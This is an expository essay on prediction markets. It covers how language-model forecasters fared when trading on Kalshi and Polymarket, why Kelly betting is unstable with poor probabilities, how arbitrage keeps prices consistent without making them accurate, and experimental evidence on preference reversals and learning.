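Gu and colleagues tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. They simulated trades at the recorded bids and asks, assuming the trades wouldn't move prices. The table shows returns on the money spent for five of the better performers, split into the formula's two parts. GPT-5.5 appears twice because they tried it with different prompts.

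| Model | From accuracy | From distance to the price | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7% | +27.2% | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3% | +16.7% | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9% | +15.9% | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −15.4% | +32.2% | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt C | −15.6% | +22.9% | +7.3% |

The first three models were more accurate than the market. GPT-5.5 was less accurate but still made money, although the result for prompt C could easily be chance. Most of the 18 models lost money.

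For the three accurate models, the rule clearly did better than simple alternatives such as betting only on the largest disagreements. Kelly betting was extremely unstable. It did 139 percentage points worse for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which means it lost everything. For GPT-5.6 Sol it did about 1,220 points better, but with a margin of error in the hundreds of millions. These results mainly show the danger of Kelly betting with unreliable probabilities, and are weak evidence of how it performs with good ones.

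Two forecasters with the same Brier score can also earn very different amounts. Gu and colleagues created four artificial forecasters that were equally accurate but differed in how often their forecasts were far from the market price and how successful those forecasts were. The rule returned between 38% and 49% when all four were slightly more accurate than the market, and lost between 30% and 77% when all four were slightly less accurate.

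They then gave Google's Gemini 3 model $200 to trade with on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, the system updated its forecasts and adjusted its holdings to match the rule. It filled 236 orders in 129 markets and ended with $360.67, a gain of 80% after $26.31 in fees. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%.

The pilot shows that the rule can be profitable despite spreads, fees and orders that don't fill. It is much weaker evidence that the profit would continue. A few trades made most of the money, no second account used a different rule for comparison, and $200 is too little to move most prices. The authors, one of whom works at Kalshi, calculate that about nine-tenths of the profit came from accuracy, but a lucky forecaster would also look accurate over so few markets.

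### The same forecasts under different trading rules

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept a set of forecasts fixed and varied only the trading rule. The forecasts came from their own trading system, Raven-Agent, which had been running on Polymarket.

| Trading rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every positive edge | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with dollars proportional to the edge | 58 | −55.5% |
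| $10 on every edge above 5 points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on every trade that passed the system's risk checks | 42 | −4.7% |
| Up to a quarter of the Kelly bet on those 42 trades | 42 | +15.9% |

The second rule looks like the one from Gu and colleagues, but it makes the dollars spent, rather than the number of shares, proportional to the edge. With an edge of 10 cents, it spends as much on 5-cent shares as on 80-cent shares, so it buys 16 times as many of the 5-cent shares. A Kelly bettor would spend nearly five times as much on the 80-cent shares. If the system's long shots did badly, this difference could explain much of the gap, though the last rule also limited the size of each bet and left out 16 of the trades.

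In one forecast, the system gave an 82% chance that oil would not reach $100 by the end of March 2026, when a NO contract cost 34.6 cents. The full Kelly bet was 72.5% of the system's money, and a quarter of that was 18.1%. Someone who gave NO only a 46% chance would
 bet the same 18.1% under full Kelly.

That caution was sensible, because the forecasts were poor. Their Brier score was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. With forecasts this poor, a profit on 42 trades needs to be tested on a larger sample, particularly as some of the contracts hadn't settled and Wang and colleagues valued them at market prices. When they added 90 trades from an earlier version of the system and put $10 on each, the return was 5.9%, which was within the margin of error of zero.

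### Six models with $10,000 each

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026, and let them make every trading decision. The models were instructed to estimate a probability, calculate the expected profit after fees, and trade only if it was positive. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

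Weather bets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions, so the results are better evidence about forecasting temperatures than about forecasting in general. The models were also older than the three that beat the market in Gu and colleagues' simulations. On Polymarket, where they could choose from all the exchange's markets, the same six models lost an average of only 1.1% in four weeks, but one never traded there and another made just 18 trades.

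Trading costs probably contributed to the losses on Kalshi. The models closed more than half of their positions before settlement, and spreads were often between 2 and 5 cents, so a model that bought a contract and later sold it usually paid the spread. Related bets added further risk. Grok 4.20, which won the largest share of its settled bets, was up 15.5% on February 6. Five days later it lost 9% of its account in a few hours when several related positions settled against it. The Kelly formula for a single contract gives stakes that are too large when many bets depend on the same event, such as a cold front.

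Zhang and colleagues recorded the models' reasoning but didn't compare the trades with the probabilities behind them. A model that lost money buying YES on snow at 40 cents may have followed a poor forecast of 60% or traded against its own forecast of 30%, and its account balance would be the same either way.

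## How does arbitrage correct inconsistent prices?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a trader has bet against her own estimate, because few traders publish their estimates. Inconsistent prices are easier to spot because anyone can add them up, and arbitrageurs make money by finding them.

### Buying both sides

Suppose YES shares are on offer at 46 cents and NO shares at 51. One of each costs 97 cents and pays $1. The total profit depends on how many shares people are offering. Say there are 200 YES shares at 46 cents and more at 48, and 300 NO shares at 51 cents and more at 53.

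| YES ask | NO ask | Cost of a pair | Pairs bought | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.46 | $0.51 | $0.97 | 200 | $6 |
| $0.48 | $0.51 | $0.99 | 100 | $1 |
| $0.48 | $0.53 | $1.01 | 0 | none |

The arbitrageur spends $293 on pairs that are certain to pay $300. Her purchases use up the cheaper offers and leave asks of 48 and 53 cents, so she stops, because another pair would cost $1.01. If the bids were too high instead, say 52 cents for YES and 50 for NO, she could buy a new pair from the exchange for $1 and sell the shares for $1.02. The Iowa markets and Polymarket both let traders create pairs this way. They also buy pairs back for $1, so she doesn't have to wait for the result to collect her $300.

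Her $7 comes from the people who posted the cheap offers, though none of them has to be wrong about the event. Someone selling YES at 46 cents may put the event's chance at 40%, and someone selling NO at 51 cents may put it at 55%, so each expects to gain 6 cents a share. But the first seller could have got a better price by buying NO at 51 cents and returning it with her YES for a dollar, which amounts to selling YES at 49 cents.

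This sort of gap can arise only when the two shares have separate lists of offers, as in Iowa, or trade on different exchanges. Kalshi and Polymarket in effect keep one list for each contract, so an offer to sell NO at 51 cents is also a bid of 49 cents for YES. The exchange would match that bid with the 46-cent offer to sell YES before any arbitrageur arrived.

### Several outcomes and linked events

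When exactly one of several candidates must win, a set of one YES share in each pays $1 in total. If the asks for four candidates are 38, 27, 19 and 12 cents, the set costs 96 cents, and buying it earns 4 cents whoever wins. A NO share in each of the four pays $3 in total, because three of them must lose. If those shares cost $2.97 altogether, buying them earns 3 cents.

With n outcomes, there is no arbitrage if a full set of YES shares costs at least $1 and a full set of NO shares costs at least n − 1 dollars, with trading costs included in both (Gebele and Matthes, 2026, *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*).

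The two trades carry different risks if the list of candidates is faulty. If a fifth person wins, the YES shares all become worthless, while the four NO shares pay $4 instead of $3. A buyer of the YES set therefore has to be sure that the list is complete, while a buyer of the NO set only has to be sure that two people on it can't both win.

Arbitrage can also link contracts on different questions. A basketball team that wins by at least two points has also won, so "Team A wins by two or more" should never cost more than "Team A wins". *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) sets out what to do when it does. Suppose YES on "Team A wins" costs 80 cents and NO on "Team A wins by two or more" costs 17 cents.

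| Result | YES on "A wins" | NO on "A wins by two or more" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins by two or more | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| A wins by one | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| A loses | $0 | $1 | $1 |

The two shares cost 97 cents and pay at least a dollar. Buying them raises the price of a win and lowers the price of a win by two or more, until the second price is no longer above the first. No arbitrage profit then remains. If a win costs 82 cents, prices of 81 cents and 30 cents for a win by two or more are both consistent with it, although basketball fans would find 30 cents absurd.

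### Missed prices in Iowa

In *Suckers are Born but Markets are Made*, Oliven and Rietz (1995) studied how often real traders overlooked such gaps. They used Iowa's market on vote shares in the 1992 presidential election, from July 17 until the vote. One contract paid $1 times George Bush's share of the two-party vote and another paid $1 times Bill Clinton's, so the pair always paid $1. A second pair divided the vote between Ross Perot and the two main parties. The exchange bought and sold pairs for $1 and charged no fees.

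Traders could always buy a share in two ways. *Peering into the Black Box* (Gruca and Rietz, 2023) gives an example from a later Iowa market, on the eve of the 2020 election. A trader could buy a Biden share directly for 90.5 cents, or she could buy a Biden-Trump pair from the exchange for $1 and sell the Trump share for 10.9 cents, which left her with a Biden share for 89.1 cents. Anyone who bought directly paid 1.4 cents more than necessary, whatever she believed and whoever won. Researchers can therefore identify this mistake without asking traders for their probabilities.

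Oliven and Rietz counted a violation by a price taker whenever the other route offered a better price at that moment. They counted a violation by a market maker when a new best bid raised the sum of the two bids above $1, or a new best ask lowered the sum of the two asks below $1. Their main results cover 5,713 of the 5,858 orders they collected.

| Order | Number | Violations | Average cost of a violation |
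|---|---|---|---|
| New best bid or ask | 3,674 | 5.39% | 7.1 cents |
| Trade at a posted price | 2,039 | 37.7% | 10.4 cents |

The violations cost only $89 in total because the average order was worth less than $9. The published article, *Suckers Are Born but Markets Are Made* (2004), still concludes that market makers err much less than price takers, and Gruca and Rietz cite the same two percentages from it.

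The definition of a violation explains part of the contrast between price takers and market makers. A buyer of either kind commits a violation if her price is higher than the cost of the other route. A price taker pays the ask, while a market maker names her own bid, which is normally lower, so she is less likely to exceed that cost even if she is no more attentive. But a seven-to-one difference is probably too large for this to explain all of it. Violations also varied with knowledge, making up 11% of orders from people who described their knowledge of financial markets as advanced and 19% of orders from beginners.

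The later market, on who would win the popular vote in 2020, produced similar figures. Gruca and Rietz found that a better price was available for 39.65% of the orders that accepted a posted price. By the 1995 definition, 4.08% of new best bids and asks created an arbitrage opportunity. A better price was available for 63% of purchases but only 11% of sales, whereas purchases had not been much worse than sales in 1992. A different trading screen may have contributed to the change.

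### How prices stay consistent when traders don't

The 2020 traders did not divide neatly into careful and careless people. Of the 218 who bought at a posted price, 177 overpaid at least once, and 125 of the 211 who posted a new best bid created an arbitrage at least once. Even so, the two prices were rarely inconsistent by more than a tenth of a cent.

One reason is that a price taker's mistake costs her money without posting a new price. Someone who pays 90.5 cents for a Biden share uses up an offer that another trader posted, and the next price shown is also one that a trader posted. If most mistakes are of this kind, they can be very common and still barely affect the quoted prices.

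A market maker's mistake appears in the prices, but another trader can quickly remove it. On March 10, 2019, a trader bid 70 cents for Biden shares while the bid for Trump shares was 33 cents, so a pair bought for $1 could be sold for $1.03. Three seconds later, another trader's computer program began selling. It sent 24 orders in about 11 seconds, sold 86 pairs, and made $2.58.

That one program did nearly all the arbitrage in the market. It traded 19,889 pairs over 21 months for a total profit of $186.52, or just under a cent a pair. Gruca and Rietz timed 196 orders that created an arbitrage opportunity open to any trader. The first arbitrage trade came within 5.6 seconds for half of these orders and within 10.5 seconds for all but two. A single participant with a script and enough money could keep prices in line without the other traders becoming more careful.

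The program explains why the prices were consistent, but not why Iowa prices are usually accurate. On the eve of the 1992 election, the market's forecasts of the three candidates' vote shares were off by an average of 0.2 percentage points, while the final polls that Oliven and Rietz list were off by 1.2 to 3.8. Forsythe and colleagues credited the accuracy of the 1988 market to its relatively unbiased "marginal traders". Berg, Forsythe and colleagues, in *Results from a Dozen Years of Election Futures Markets Research*, reach the same conclusion from several studies.

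### How much money has arbitrage made on Polymarket?

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can follow each account. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) examined markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. They grouped trades that one account made within about an hour and calculated the profit that the combined position guaranteed.

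| Strategy | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Buying YES and NO on one contract for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
| Selling YES and NO on one contract for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
| Buying YES across a set of exclusive outcomes | $11.1 million |
| Buying NO across a set of exclusive outcomes | $17.3 million |
| Selling across a set of exclusive outcomes | $0.6 million |
| Trading logically linked markets | $0.1 million |

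Arbitrage profits totaled an estimated $39.6 million. The most successful account made $2 million from about 4,000 transactions, and the top ten accounts made about a fifth of the total.

Linked markets contributed little, partly because Saguillo and colleagues found few of them. They had a language model compare 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 American elections, and it flagged 1,576 as dependent. After an automatic check and a review by hand, only 13 pairs met their definition. Many of the others were more loosely related pairs, such as a market on who would win a swing state and one on who would win the presidency.

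The hour-long window is a serious weakness in the profit estimate. Suppose a trader buys YES at 46 cents because she thinks it is cheap. Forty minutes later good news arrives, NO falls to 40 cents, and she buys that too. She has locked in 14 cents, and the method counts it as arbitrage, but for forty minutes she was betting on the event. If the price had moved the other way, she would have had no guaranteed profit to count. The $39.6 million therefore probably includes some winnings from successful speculators but not the losses of unsuccessful ones.

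Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used a much stricter test. They looked only at sets of mutually exclusive outcomes and considered two ways of collecting the profit. A trader can buy a complete set and hold it until the result is known, or use a converter that Polymarket introduced in November 2023.

Suppose there are three candidates, and NO costs 52 cents on the first and 68 cents on the second. If either of those two wins, one of the NO shares pays a dollar. If the third wins, both do. The two shares are therefore worth the same as a dollar plus a YES share in the third candidate, and the converter makes that exchange immediately. If someone is bidding 23 cents for that YES share, a trader who bought both NO shares for $1.20 can sell it and end up with $1.23 without waiting for the election.

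Gebele and colleagues counted a conversion only if the trader had acquired the NO shares within the previous ten seconds or so, and a complete set only if the trader had assembled it within ten minutes. On events that Polymarket listed up to the end of 2025, traders made an estimated $1.09 million from conversions and $32,000 from complete sets held to the end. These figures exclude another $382,000 that three accounts appeared to make in seven minutes one evening, because it looked more like money passing between related accounts than ordinary arbitrage.

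For the markets that Saguillo and colleagues studied, the stricter test gives $291,424, less than a hundredth of the earlier $39.6 million. This is probably too low, because it leaves out anyone who skipped a hopeless candidate to save trouble or took a minute to collect the shares before converting them. But it is better evidence of how much traders made without betting on the outcome, since nearly everything it counts is an identifiable arbitrage. The larger figure covers a broader activity, and nobody has worked out how much of it was risk-free.

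Competition also seems to have made conversions less profitable. The median profit per conversion was about a dollar until July 2024 and about 8 cents by early 2026.

### Why a gap on the screen may not be a profit

Cheng and colleagues recorded the offers themselves, which show more directly what a trader could have bought. They took 75 million snapshots of Polymarket's order books for 173 professional basketball games in February and March 2026, checking each market every four or five seconds.

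Of 37 apparent arbitrages within single contracts, 30 were rejected because the game had already ended. After a game ends, active traders withdraw their offers and wait for the official result, so mostly old orders remain. The other seven arbitrages lasted a median of 3.6 seconds, about the time between two snapshots.

Even those seven may not have been real. Gebele and colleagues replayed a week of Polymarket's data feed, more than 308 million messages, and compared the YES and NO offers on each contract. The two lists were exact mirror images except for 20 isolated mismatches, which they attributed to errors in the feed. This also casts doubt on the $10.6 million that Saguillo and colleagues attribute to buying and selling both sides of one contract. Some traders did acquire both sides for less than a dollar, but probably at different times, as the price moved.

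Cheng and colleagues found more opportunities in linked contracts. They compared the market on which team would win with those on the margin of victory, and found 290 usable gaps, mostly in the last minutes of games. The median gap during play lasted 16 seconds, and the median return was 1%. But in 77% of cases there weren't enough shares on offer to spend $100. The average trade in those cases was about 15 pairs, on which a 1% return is 15 cents. Someone who caught every gap and spent up to $100 on each would have made $560 in a month, or a little over $3 a game. None of the trades received the double payout for a narrow win.

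Buying a pair also takes two orders, and Saguillo and colleagues point out that one may succeed while the other fails. Suppose a trader buys YES at 46 cents, but somebody else takes the 51-cent NO offers first and the next ones cost 56. Completing the pair would now cost $1.02, a certain loss of 2 cents. Keeping the YES share alone is a bet on the event, so she has to estimate its probability quickly, which she didn't need to do for the arbitrage. If her estimate is 40%, she expects to lose 6 cents by keeping the share, so she should complete the pair. If her estimate is 50%, she should keep the share, provided she doesn't mind the risk.

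Some real price gaps persist because traders have to wait to collect the profit. Polymarket's converter turns NO shares into YES shares but not the reverse, so a trader who buys a complete set of YES shares for 97 cents has her money tied up until the result. In sampled hours of order-book data from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which YES shares were too cheap relative to NO shares, even after fees, and only 36 in which NO shares were too cheap.

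Their analysis measured how long 624 gaps lasted, and 366 of them stayed open for at least 50 minutes. Among the shorter gaps, the median was 16 seconds when YES was cheap and 8 seconds when NO was cheap, though the 8-second figure comes from only five gaps. The converter is a plausible reason for the imbalance between the two kinds of gap. The older version of Polymarket, which had no converter, had about equal numbers of each, but it also differed in many other ways.

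### Prices that are consistent and wrong

Suppose YES costs 30 cents and NO costs 70, and the event is in fact 60% likely. Buying both costs a dollar and pays a dollar, so an arbitrageur has no profit to make. The same would be true at 10 and 90 cents, or at 60 and 40. Arbitrage makes the two prices sum to a dollar, whether or not they match the event's probability.

Arbitrage can even spread an error from one contract to another. Suppose that in October 2012 shares in Mitt Romney and Barack Obama were correctly priced at 41 and 59 cents, and a large buyer then bid 49 for Romney. The two prices would add up to $1.08, so arbitrageurs would sell both shares. If the buyer kept buying, Romney would stay at 49 cents and the selling would push Obama down to 51. The prices would be consistent again, but both would be wrong. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, which traces every account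 in Intrade's market on that election, reports signs that a single large trader was manipulating the price, which arbitrage between the two candidates could not have corrected.

Arbitrage also spreads good information between prices in the same way. Suppose someone who knows that Team A's star player is fit bids up "Team A wins by two or more". As soon as that price exceeds the price of "Team A wins", arbitrage will raise the price of "Team A wins". The arbitrageur does not need to know whether the trader who moved the price was better informed than the one who left it alone.

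Iowa's prices in 1996 were consistent but wrong. Traders could buy and sell a complete set of shares for a fixed price throughout the campaign, just as they could in 1992. Yet in the last days the forecast of Bill Clinton's lead over Bob Dole moved away from the eventual result, and on the eve of the election it was further off than at any time since March. Berg and colleagues think a large amount of cash from new traders caused the error. In 1992, by contrast, the final forecast was almost exact, even though a better price had been available for more than a third of the trades at posted prices.

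Only informed speculation can move a price of 30 cents towards 60, and it takes far more money than keeping two prices consistent. In a market of Kelly bettors, the price is the average of their estimates, weighted by wealth. If the existing traders have $10,000 between them and an average estimate of 30%, a newcomer whose estimate is 60% needs another $10,000 to raise the price to 45 cents, and $40,000 to raise it to 54. She also has to be right for her trades to correct the price. If the true chance is 30%, her $40,000 still raises the price to 54 cents, which is 24 cents too high.

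## Does losing to arbitrageurs change the trader?

A trader whose bid gave the Iowa arbitrage program its profit may not have noticed anything, because her order went through at the price she named. Her losses could still affect later prices, either because she learns to be more consistent or because she has less money to trade. The best evidence on learning comes from laboratory experiments with gambles, in which the experimenters acted as arbitrageurs.

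### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Suppose a safe gamble has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. A long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people say they would rather play the safe gamble but then put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal.

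Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, reported the first experiments. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, set out the 1,038 answers from one of them:

| | Safe gamble priced higher | Long shot priced higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe gamble | 88 | 441 |
| Chose the long shot | 32 | 477 |

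People who chose the safe gamble put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time, while people who chose the long shot put a higher price on the safe gamble only 6% of the time.

Those gambles were imaginary, but Braga (2003, *Preference Reversal*) describes similar results with real money, including among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. The economists Grether and Plott (1979, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*) designed experiments to discredit the finding, but their results confirmed it.

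Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a gamble by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards too little. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) later found support for this by offering people a choice between each gamble and a sum of cash between the two prices those people had named. According to Braga, in about two-thirds of these cases people preferred the cash to each gamble, even though they had priced the long shot above it. The main mistake therefore seems to be pricing the long shot too high.

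### Trading against the reversal

Suppose someone prefers a safe gamble to a long shot but prices the safe gamble at $3 and the long shot at $5. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe gamble, which she prefers, and buy that back for $3. She ends up with no gamble and $2 less. She loses money in the same way as in the purchase at 65 cents and sale at 46, except that here a swap comes between the purchase and the sale.

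Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) tried this with real money. By Braga's account, participants received $7, chose between the gambles in six pairs, and priced each gamble. The experimenters said only that they might make any trade the answers allowed. They then ran the cycle once for each pair on which a participant had reversed, and everyone repeated the whole exercise. Other participants did the same tasks without the arbitrage.

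| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person, no arbitrage | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Reversals per person, with arbitrage | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Average price gap in a reversal, no arbitrage | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Average price gap in a reversal, with arbitrage | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Reversals fell by a third among people who had faced arbitrage and by a ninth among the others. Braga concludes that losing money made people less inconsistent. That is probably right, but the arbitrage group had more reversals before anyone had lost anything, and ended up about level with the other group. If its high starting figure was partly chance, some of the fall would have happened without arbitrage.

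Chu and Chu (1990) used a harsher version. They told 83 people in advance that they would have to make any trades their answers implied. Whenever someone reversed, the experimenters ran the cycle and presented the same pair again, repeating this until the person's answers were consistent. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Only 16 reversed on the second pair and 7 on the third.

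Some of that improvement may have come from practice. The clearest evidence that the losses mattered is from the third pair, where 1 of the 40 people who had already lost money reversed, compared with 6 of the 43 who hadn't. The 40 had been more error-prone, so one would otherwise expect them to reverse more often.

The lesson also seems to carry over to choices where nobody exploits mistakes. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that people who had learned consistency under market-like discipline were more consistent in other tasks, even in hypothetical choices about environmental prizes such as the chance of seeing a grizzly bear.

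### Better values, or a way to avoid the trap?

Braga objects that the preferences of Chu and Chu's participants were irrelevant because they never got to play the gambles. Someone who preferred the safe gamble could price it at $3 and the long shot at $2.99, and the experimenters could take no money from her. The same would be true if she priced them at 30 cents and 29 cents. Participants lose money in the cycle when their prices rank the gambles in the opposite order to their preferences, but those losses don't show what either gamble is worth.

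Cherry and colleagues provide some evidence of deeper learning. Their participants became consistent by lowering their prices for risky gambles, without changing their choices. If they had been overpricing long shots, this was the right correction. But cutting the higher price is also the obvious way to stop losing money, so they may have done it only for that reason.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that in a follow-up by Cherry and Shogren (2007), hypothetical examples of the trap had the same effects as real losses. Learning about the trap also tended to lower people's prices for unlikely prizes in unrelated tasks, so anyone who had priced those prizes correctly would then price them too low.

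Another possibility is that people had consistent values all along and made random slips. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz test a model in which a share m of people truly prefer the safe gamble, and everyone sometimes errs when choosing or pricing. If a, b, c and d are the shares of answers in the four cells of the first table, reading across each row, the model requires

m(1 − m) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c).

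For Lichtenstein and Slovic's answers, the right-hand side is 0.29. Since m(1 − m) can't be more than 0.25, random slips can't explain those answers. But the model usually fits when people play for real money. For example, it fits Grether and Plott's paid group if 12% of people truly preferred the safe gamble, with errors in 32% of choices and 8% of prices. However, a model with three adjustable numbers can match many such tables, so the fit shows only that stable values are possible.

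### Learning from an ordinary market

Few traders go through such an obvious cycle. Loomes and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory it occurs mostly in confidence tricks, and that professional arbitrage affects ordinary consumers only indirectly.

Experiments with repeated markets but no arbitrage have produced conflicting evidence on how much people learn. In Cox and Grether (1993), *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, groups of five people offered to sell the same gamble in five successive auctions. The person with the lowest asking price sold at the second-lowest price. According to Braga's figures, the usual reversal appeared in 27 of 60 comparisons between a choice and the first-round prices, but in only 10 by the fifth round. Reversals in the opposite direction rose from 2 to 8.

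They may have learned by copying the market price. If five people ask $3, $4, $5, $6 and $9, the price is $4, so anyone who moves towards it will usually lower her ask. Asking prices for long shots vary more, so they have further to fall. Loomes and colleagues controlled for this effect in an experiment and found that preference reversal did not fade with repetition, although the gap between people's buying and selling prices did. In *The Market*, List and Millimet report a field experiment with more than 800 people, which found that market experience did make preferences more consistent.

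Traders learn slowly partly because they lose money on only some of their mistakes. Suppose a share is worth 45 cents to a trader and she bids 65. If the lowest ask is 40 cents, she buys at 40 and has made a good trade. If the lowest ask is 70, she buys nothing. She makes a bad trade only if she buys at a price between 45 and 65 cents, and even then she profits if the share pays a dollar.

All of these experiments concern the value of gambles, mostly with known odds, so applying their results to probabilities is an inference. A trader who repeatedly bought at 65 cents and sold at 46 would plausibly learn to stop. But she could stop by quoting 65 cents for both buying and selling. Arbitrageurs could then no longer exploit the difference, though with p = 0.45 she would still expect to lose 20 cents on every share she bought. Losing to arbitrageurs can therefore teach her to make her prices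 consistent without bringing them any closer to her own estimate.

### How money moves to the better forecaster

Arbitrage rarely takes enough money to drive anyone out of a market. The Iowa program made less than $200 in 21 months. Traders can lose far more on ordinary bets, and those losses reduce their influence on the price even if they never change their minds.

Suppose Nora and Owen each have $500 and bet with each other on a series of similar events. Nora always gives each event an 80% chance, and Owen gives it 40%. Both make full Kelly bets, so the price is the average of their estimates, weighted by wealth. It starts at 60 cents. Nora stakes half her money on YES, which buys about 417 shares for $250, and Owen buys the same number of NO shares for $167. If the event happens, Nora wins Owen's $167.

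| Round | Price | Result | Nora's money | Owen's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.600 | Happens | $667 | $333 |
| 2 | $0.667 | Happens | $800 | $200 |
| 3 | $0.720 | Fails | $571 | $429 |
| 4 | $0.629 | Happens | $727 | $273 |

The price for a fifth round would be 69 cents, up from 60, because money has changed hands. Both estimates have stayed the same.

Suppose an observer with no money at stake initially thinks Nora and Owen are equally likely to be right. After each result, the observer uses Bayes' rule to multiply the weight on each forecaster by the probability that forecaster gave to the result, then divides by the weighted average of the two probabilities. After the first event happens, the weight on Nora is 0.5 × 0.80/0.60, or 67%. After four rounds it is 73%, the same as her share of the money.

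If a Kelly bettor gives an event probability p and the market price is q, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. In this market, q is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that Kelly bettors redistribute wealth according to Bayes' law, so each bettor's share of the total always matches the weight a Bayesian would give that bettor's probability, starting from the initial shares as the prior.

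This limits how much worse the market can do than its best forecaster. The prices gave the four results that occurred a combined probability of 0.600 × 0.667 × 0.280 × 0.629, or about 0.070. Nora's estimates gave them 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.102. That is 1.45 times the market's probability, and her wealth has grown by the same factor. She began with half the money, so her wealth can at most double, and this ratio can never exceed 2, however many rounds they play. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if a trader starts with a share w of the money, the market's total logarithmic error can exceed hers by at most ln(1/w), whatever the results.

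A market can still settle on the wrong price if no trader has the right estimate. Nora eventually wins nearly all the money if the event happens more than about 61% of the time. If its true frequency is 65%, the price will start at 60 cents and approach 80, ending much further from the truth. When traders' opinions vary more, one of them is likely to be nearly right. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated fifty Kelly bettors, and when the event happened 3 times in 15, the bettors with estimates near 20% were the richest.

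The process can also be slow. If the true chance is 55%, one trader says 55% and another says 50%, it takes about 460 events on average for the first to have ten times as much money as the second. If the events were presidential elections held every four years, that would take more than 1,800 years.

### When the better forecaster doesn't win

A good forecaster can lose money by betting too much. The trader who was right about a 60% chance bet twice the Kelly amount at 50 cents and ended up with less than the $1,000 she started with. Over the same 100 bets, a trader who wrongly put the chance at 55% and bet the full Kelly amount, 10% of her money each time, would have turned $1,000 into about $4,500.

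In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that if all traders save the same share of their wealth, those who maximise the expected logarithm of wealth using correct probabilities come to dominate the market. If nobody bets that way, the most successful traders need not be the most accurate.

Alvaro Sandroni reached a more encouraging result in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) by letting people choose how much to save. If everyone is equally patient and the market is complete, accurate forecasters eventually prevail, whatever their attitude to risk. In a complete market, people can trade claims on every possible sequence of future events. Each person buys more claims on the sequences she thinks others underrate. Over time, an accurate forecaster will have given the sequence that occurs a far higher probability than an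 inaccurate forecaster did, so she will own many more of the claims that pay out.

Patience matters because patient traders spend less and so keep more money in the market. Suppose Nora correctly gives an event a 55% chance each year and Owen gives it 50%. His error costs him about 0.5% a year relative to her. If he values next year's spending at 99% of this year's and she values it at 98%, his greater patience gains him about 1% a year, so he eventually holds nearly all of their combined wealth.

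Blume and Easley showed in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) that selection can also fail when markets are incomplete. For example, someone who overestimates her investment returns may save more than a realist, and so grow richer despite her mistake.

Prediction markets are far from complete, and traders can bring in money from outside. In a complete market, people could sell claims on their future wages, so someone who kept making bad bets could lose those wages before earning them. A trader on Kalshi can lose her whole balance and deposit more after payday. New traders can also arrive with poor estimates and plenty of cash, as may have happened in Iowa in 1996.

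Suppose Nora and Owen both start every round with $500. After each round, the winner withdraws the winnings and the loser replaces the losses, which Owen does from his salary. If the event happens 75% of the time, Nora makes an average of $62.50 a round, but the price stays at 60 cents.

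## Why do gaps between estimates and prices last, and how have large ones closed?

Nora's market stayed at the wrong price because she kept withdrawing her winnings. But even a trader who is right and has plenty of money can sensibly leave a wrong price alone, because correcting it would cost more than it would earn. These costs are easiest to see when the outcome is no longer in doubt.

### Waiting for a certain dollar

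Suppose a share costs 97 cents and is sure to pay $1 in a year. The buyer makes 3 cents on 97, a return of 3.1%. If a savings account pays 4%, the same 97 cents would grow to almost $1.01 there, so someone who is certain of the outcome should still leave the share alone unless it falls to about 96 cents. The return depends heavily on the wait:

| Time until the 97-cent share pays $1 | Annual return |
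|---|---|
| One month | 44% |
| Three months | 13% |
| Six months | 6.3% |
| One year | 3.1% |
| Two years | 1.5% |

If NO is certain to pay, YES can stay near 4 cents for a year even though it has no chance of paying. That price reflects interest on the money tied up in NO, not a 4% chance of YES. In 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and NO traded at around 96 cents for months. According to *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, a buyer would have earned about 4.2% after locking up the money for most of the year.

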